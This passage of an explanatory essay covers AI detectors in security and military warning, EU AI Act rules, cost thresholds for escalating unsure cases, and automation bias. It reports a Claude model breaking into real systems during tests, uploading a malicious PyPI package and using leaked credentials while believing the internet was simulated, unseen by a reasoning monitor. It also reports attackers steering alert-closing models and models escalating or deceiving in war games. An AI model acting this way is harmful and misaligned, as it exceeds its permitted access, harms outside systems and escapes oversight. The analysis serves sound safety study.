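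The Act also gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system significantly affects them. The authority must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This seems to require much less than an account of what happened inside the network. A border agency might comply by explaining that a high score led to an interview, and that the officer refused entry because the traveller's answers contradicted the visa application. Other laws can restrict this right, which matters in policing.

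As of December 2026, the high-risk rules don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for policing and border systems. The right to an explanation also depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so it is unlikely to have much effect before then. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, and the deadline for the EU's large border databases is the end of 2030.

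Since 2 February 2025, nobody has been allowed to use AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The prohibition doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The prohibition is similar to the rule in *Terry* in that a prediction about a type of person can't replace facts about what someone has done.

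The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't apply to a missile-warning model. An ordinary company's intrusion detector isn't normally on its high-risk list.

### Reliability, explanation and answerability

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people implicitly adopt reliabilism when they use machine learning. They think that some decisions also need a moral justification, which a good track record can't supply, and that organisations should surround the system's output with sound human procedures. A wrongly detained traveller may want to know how often the system is right, why it picked them, and who will deal with the mistake. A source can meet one of these demands without meeting the others.

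| Source of the judgement | Is there evidence that it is reliable? | Can anyone give reasons in the individual case? | Does anyone answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified sniffer dog | Yes, from controlled tests | No | The handler and the police force |
| Airport officer scoring signs of stress | Very little | Yes, the signs | The agency |
| Anonymous tip about a gun | No | No | Nobody |
| Rented fast model that blocks connections | Only if the company has tested it on its own traffic | Not from the model | Only if the company has put someone in charge |

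Reliability matters in all these cases, because a good explanation or an apology does not make a poor detector more accurate. Explanations matter more when a detector has little track record. No missile-warning system has a record of detecting real nuclear attacks, so an officer has to check whether the details make sense, such as whether radar confirms what the satellites show. A company that has checked thousands of a detector's verdicts on similar traffic has less need of reasons for each new verdict.

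People also need explanations to challenge decisions. A traveller can dispute the claim that she paid in cash, but a score of 0.83 gives her nothing specific to dispute. Knowing that the system is right 95% of the time doesn't help her show that it is wrong about her. A company can block a suspicious connection without explaining why, but an employee who loses access to a computer or is accused of theft has a stronger claim to an explanation.

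People can answer for a system only if they have some power over it. A company that rents Jev can't change its weights, but it chooses the questions, the threshold and what happens when a probability exceeds it. Somebody at the company can therefore take responsibility for those choices. To investigate a mistake, that person will need a record of the model's version, the evidence it received, the probability it returned and the action that followed. They may be able to rerun the case, but only if TypeSafe still offers that version.

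The person in charge can restore an employee's access or compensate a traveller for a missed flight. Nobody could reverse or compensate for a nuclear war that began with a false alarm, so holding someone responsible afterwards can't make up for weak evidence before the decision.

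## When should a machine's judgement be acted on, checked or overruled?

Whoever runs a detector needs a rule for acting on its probabilities. A company can allow a connection, block it, or escalate it, which means paying for a review by an analyst or a slower model. The cheapest choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much each mistake would cost.

### The cost of allowing, blocking and reviewing

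Suppose a connection has a probability p of being an attack. Blocking a harmless connection costs $20, missing an attack costs $1,000, and a review costs $2 and, for now, always finds the right answer. The figures are invented. The average costs are

allow: 1,000p

block: 20(1 − p)

review: 2.

Allowing is cheaper than reviewing when 1,000p is less than 2, which means p is below 0.002. Blocking is cheaper than reviewing when 20(1 − p) is less than 2, which means p is above 0.9. The company should review everything in between.

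| Probability of an attack | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 | $19.98 | $2 | Allow |
| 5% | $50 | $19 | $2 | Review |
| 50% | $500 | $10 | $2 | Review |
| 95% | $950 | $1 | $2 | Block |

The engineer C. K. Chow published the classic version of this rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes, with a penalty of 1 for either kind of mistake and c for declining to decide. The program then decides only if p is below c or above 1 − c. If the two kinds of mistake have different penalties, the limits become R/M and 1 − R/F, where R, M and F are the penalties for a review, a missed attack and a false block.

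Without reviews, the company should block anything with a probability above 20/1,020, or about 2%. A review saves the most at that probability, but even there it saves nothing if it costs more than about $19.60.

On the invented network with 100 attacks a day, each of the detector's 1,089 alerts has about an 8.3% chance of being real. Reviewing them all would cost $2,178, while blocking them all would cost $19,980 in interrupted work. The other 98,911 connections each have a 0.01% chance of being an attack, so the company should allow them, although the ten attacks among them will cost $10,000.

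### When the stated probability is wrong

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose an overconfident model assigns a 0.95 probability of attack to each connection in a group, but only 60% of them are attacks. The company expects blocking to cost $20 × 0.05 = $1 per connection, so it blocks them all without a review. Blocking actually costs $20 × 0.4 = $8 per connection on average, four times the $2 cost of a review.

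Much smaller errors can cost more at the low end of the scale. If a model states 0.001 and the true probability is 0.01, the company will allow the connection at an average cost of $10 when it could have reviewed it for $2. This error of less than one percentage point wastes $8, more than the $6 wasted by the 35-point error above, yet it would barely raise the model's average calibration error.

Jev's raw probabilities apparently never fall below 0.01, so a company that applied the rule to them would never allow any connection. Reviewing all 100,000 daily connections would cost $200,000, twice as much as letting every attack through.

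Researchers have long known about this weakness. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known. It cites later work which found that his rule did badly when the estimates contained large errors, and which proposed using data to set a separate limit for each class. For a fast model whose calibration varies from task to task, this means choosing both limits from past cases on the company's own network.

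### Passing unsure cases to a slower model

Several teams measured this kind of escalation in 2026. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Jev decide which of two chatbot answers was better. If Jev's probability for its chosen answer was below 0.9, GPT-6 judged the pair instead, without seeing Jev's verdict. For the first two rows of the table, they set this threshold before looking at the test results. For the last row, they chose stricter thresholds using 100 labelled pairs from each of two new collections.

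| Pairs of answers | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 if unsure | GPT-6 alone | Passed on | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| Hard questions of correctness | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new collections | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The combination can beat GPT-6 because Jev is right about some pairs that GPT-6 gets wrong. It saves less on hard questions, where Jev is more often unsure. It is also weaker when the worse answer is written more elaborately. On such pairs, 7.9% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. This is worrying for security, since a fraudster can put a lot of effort into a convincing email.

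Li and colleagues also worked out how to choose a threshold from few examples. For each labelled case, d is 1 if only the combination is right, −1 if only the slower model is right, and 0 otherwise. They accept a threshold only if

average of d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02,

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of cases. The subtraction allows for bad luck in a small sample. With about 100 cases, it cut the risk of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. But 100 randomly chosen network connections would probably contain no attacks at all, so a security team would need far more cases or a sample enriched with attacks.

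GPT-6 cost about 1.2 cents per judgement in these tests. If it were never wrong, the cost rule would send it nearly every connection, because a review costs so little compared with a $1,000 attack. Its mistakes and its delay (a median of 1.9 seconds, compared with 0.15 for Jev) therefore matter more than its price, though the price can still add up over millions of cases. In *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reasoning model was the most accurate of 30 models but cost about 70 times as much as a fast language model.

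Escalating a model's unsure cases can raise accuracy, barely change it or lower it. Li and colleagues report that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that three low-priced language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. Passing on Jev's unsure cases saved money but was therefore barely more accurate than using the best single model. *CT0* describes a security model that can answer at once or write text first. When the model passed its unsure cases to the slower mode, its accuracy at reviewing Java code for weaknesses rose from 84.1% to 90.2%. Its accuracy at recognising when an AI model had refused a request fell from 96.5% to 82.3%, because the slower mode was right only 76.7% of the time.

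### Letting a language model close alerts

A slower model can also do harm if it is allowed to dismiss cases. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the network of a large technology company, with 26 types of attack among about 415,000 recorded events a day. Detectors combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model then decided which alerts to close before an analyst saw them. It removed 90% of the false alarms, but closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that reached it. Attackers could increase that share by writing cover stories into fields they controlled.

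Canale got better results by restricting the model. In the final design, the most serious alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close other alerts only if it is at least 90% confident. Over three simulated periods, 61% of all attacks reached the analysts, along with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. Over three new periods, 57% of attacks reached the analysts and the model dismissed four. The system detected only 17% of attacks of types that had not been used to tune it, so the restrictions don't make up for detectors that miss attacks.

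*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses instructions to make a language model more reluctant to dismiss alerts. The model may call an alert false if it finds a harmless explanation or if the alert itself contains nothing suspicious, but not just because it failed to find other signs of an attack. This caution fits the cost rule, since a missed attack in the example costs 50 times as much as a false block.

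### When slower reasoning discounts evidence

After hours of reasoning, a model can dismiss something it would have recognised immediately. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

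During the run, the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the result of each action, without the rest of the history, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. The original model clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the copies were asked directly. But the original model often raised the question itself, and it attributed 72% of the results to the simulation.

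The model's own recent activity seems to have made it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came just before the next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic also found that a monitoring program that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the program to treat the surroundings as simulated. A company that escalates a case to a second model should therefore give it the original evidence, without a long account of why the first model judged the case harmless.

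In a simulated version of the test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

### Do people correct the machine?

The cost rule assumed that reviewers are always right. If a reviewer misses a share m of attacks, a review costs an average of $2 + $1,000mp. With m at 10%, the company should block anything with an attack probability above 15% instead of sending it for review. At a probability of 50%, blocking costs $10, while a review costs $2 plus an average of $50 for missed attacks. Even a 1% miss rate lowers the upper limit for review from 90% to 60%.

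A machine's advice can affect the share of attacks that a reviewer misses. People with automation bias accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment on this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants were told that the adviser had either finished extensive testing or was still being tested.

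Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice is right, so these rates measure reliance on AI rather than bias alone.

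*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. Across all the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, whether the AI was right or wrong, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3% after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

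The cadets' training may explain their better results, but the study can't establish this because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets did respond more to evidence of quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly finished testing.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds, much more often than they followed wrong advice. This may have been more reasonable than it sounds, since about half of the advice was wrong. A real detector may be right nearly all the time, and a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems. People may therefore check a better detector less carefully. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an analyst usually starts from the machine's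 alert. The experiment didn't test whether people notice a threat when the machine raises no alarm.

Relying on a machine's wrong judgement and rejecting its correct one have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification, together with a habit of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues report that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification. Neither always deferring to the machine nor always overruling it when uneasy would have been right in both cases.

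### Petrov's gut feeling and his reasons

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

In a 1999 interview with the Washington Post, Petrov said he had "a funny feeling in my gut". He also gave reasons that others could examine. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the warning system was new and didn't fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even.

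The small number of missiles was by itself strong evidence of a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of real attacks would begin with only five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show about that many. Seeing five missiles would then reduce the odds of a real attack by a factor of 50. If the odds had been even beforehand, the probability of a real attack would fall to about 2%.

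Nobody can tell how much each reason, or the feeling, contributed to his decision. The feeling may have been a quick response to the same oddities that he later listed. His superiors couldn't check the feeling, but they could check whether radar had detected anything. A warning system can make such checks easier by showing officers the number of missiles and the separate sensor readings as well as an overall probability. But every minute spent waiting for radar confirmation still leaves less time to respond to a real attack.

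### Could AI surpass a commander's intuition?

Armies already use AI to speed up decisions about targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that in the 2026 war against Iran, the US military's Maven Smart System got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders still made the decisions, but military writers disagree about whether they always should.

Stephen Gerras and Andrew Hill of the US Army War College argue in War Room's *Meat Versus Machines* that AI may surpass commanders' intuition. They want military research to assume that human intuition has no inherent advantage. Gut feelings that evolved in a very different world can mislead, and war seldom meets the conditions for reliable expert intuition. An AI system can also learn from mistakes that a commander might not survive.

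Gerras and Hill's criticism of commanders is convincing, but much of it applies to AI too. Even if a system survives a lost battle, that doesn't show whether a different order would have won it. Gerras and Hill also rely on research in which simple formulas beat experts, but those formulas were based on many past cases with known outcomes.

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that command depends on abduction, or inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. An officer who sees an enemy withdraw has to work out whether it is retreating, setting a trap or doing something nobody has considered. They say AI systems instead generalise from data. In their view, such systems can help with narrow tasks but can't command, because war lacks the fixed rules of a game like chess.

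This objection is strong against System One models, which can only choose from explanations that someone has already listed, but weaker against models that write out their reasoning. In another of the incidents that Anthropic assessed, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It came up with an explanation that nobody had given it, that it was on a full copy of the internet, even though most of its evidence pointed the other way. It eventually saw that this was false and stopped its attack. But when Anthropic reran parts of the incident, the model usually continued the attack, which suggests it was unreliable at giving up a false explanation.

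Studies of simulated crises don't clearly support either side. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries and found that all five models they tested tended to escalate conflicts, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models reasoned about each other's beliefs and tried to deceive each other, which is more than Hunter and Bowen's argument would lead us to expect. But none ever chose to give way, even under severe pressure.

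These games had no correct answers, so they show a model's tendencies better than the quality of its judgement. A more useful test for a warning centre would give models and officers a mix of simulated attacks and false alarms without telling them which were which. Researchers could then count how often each believed a false warning or dismissed a real one.
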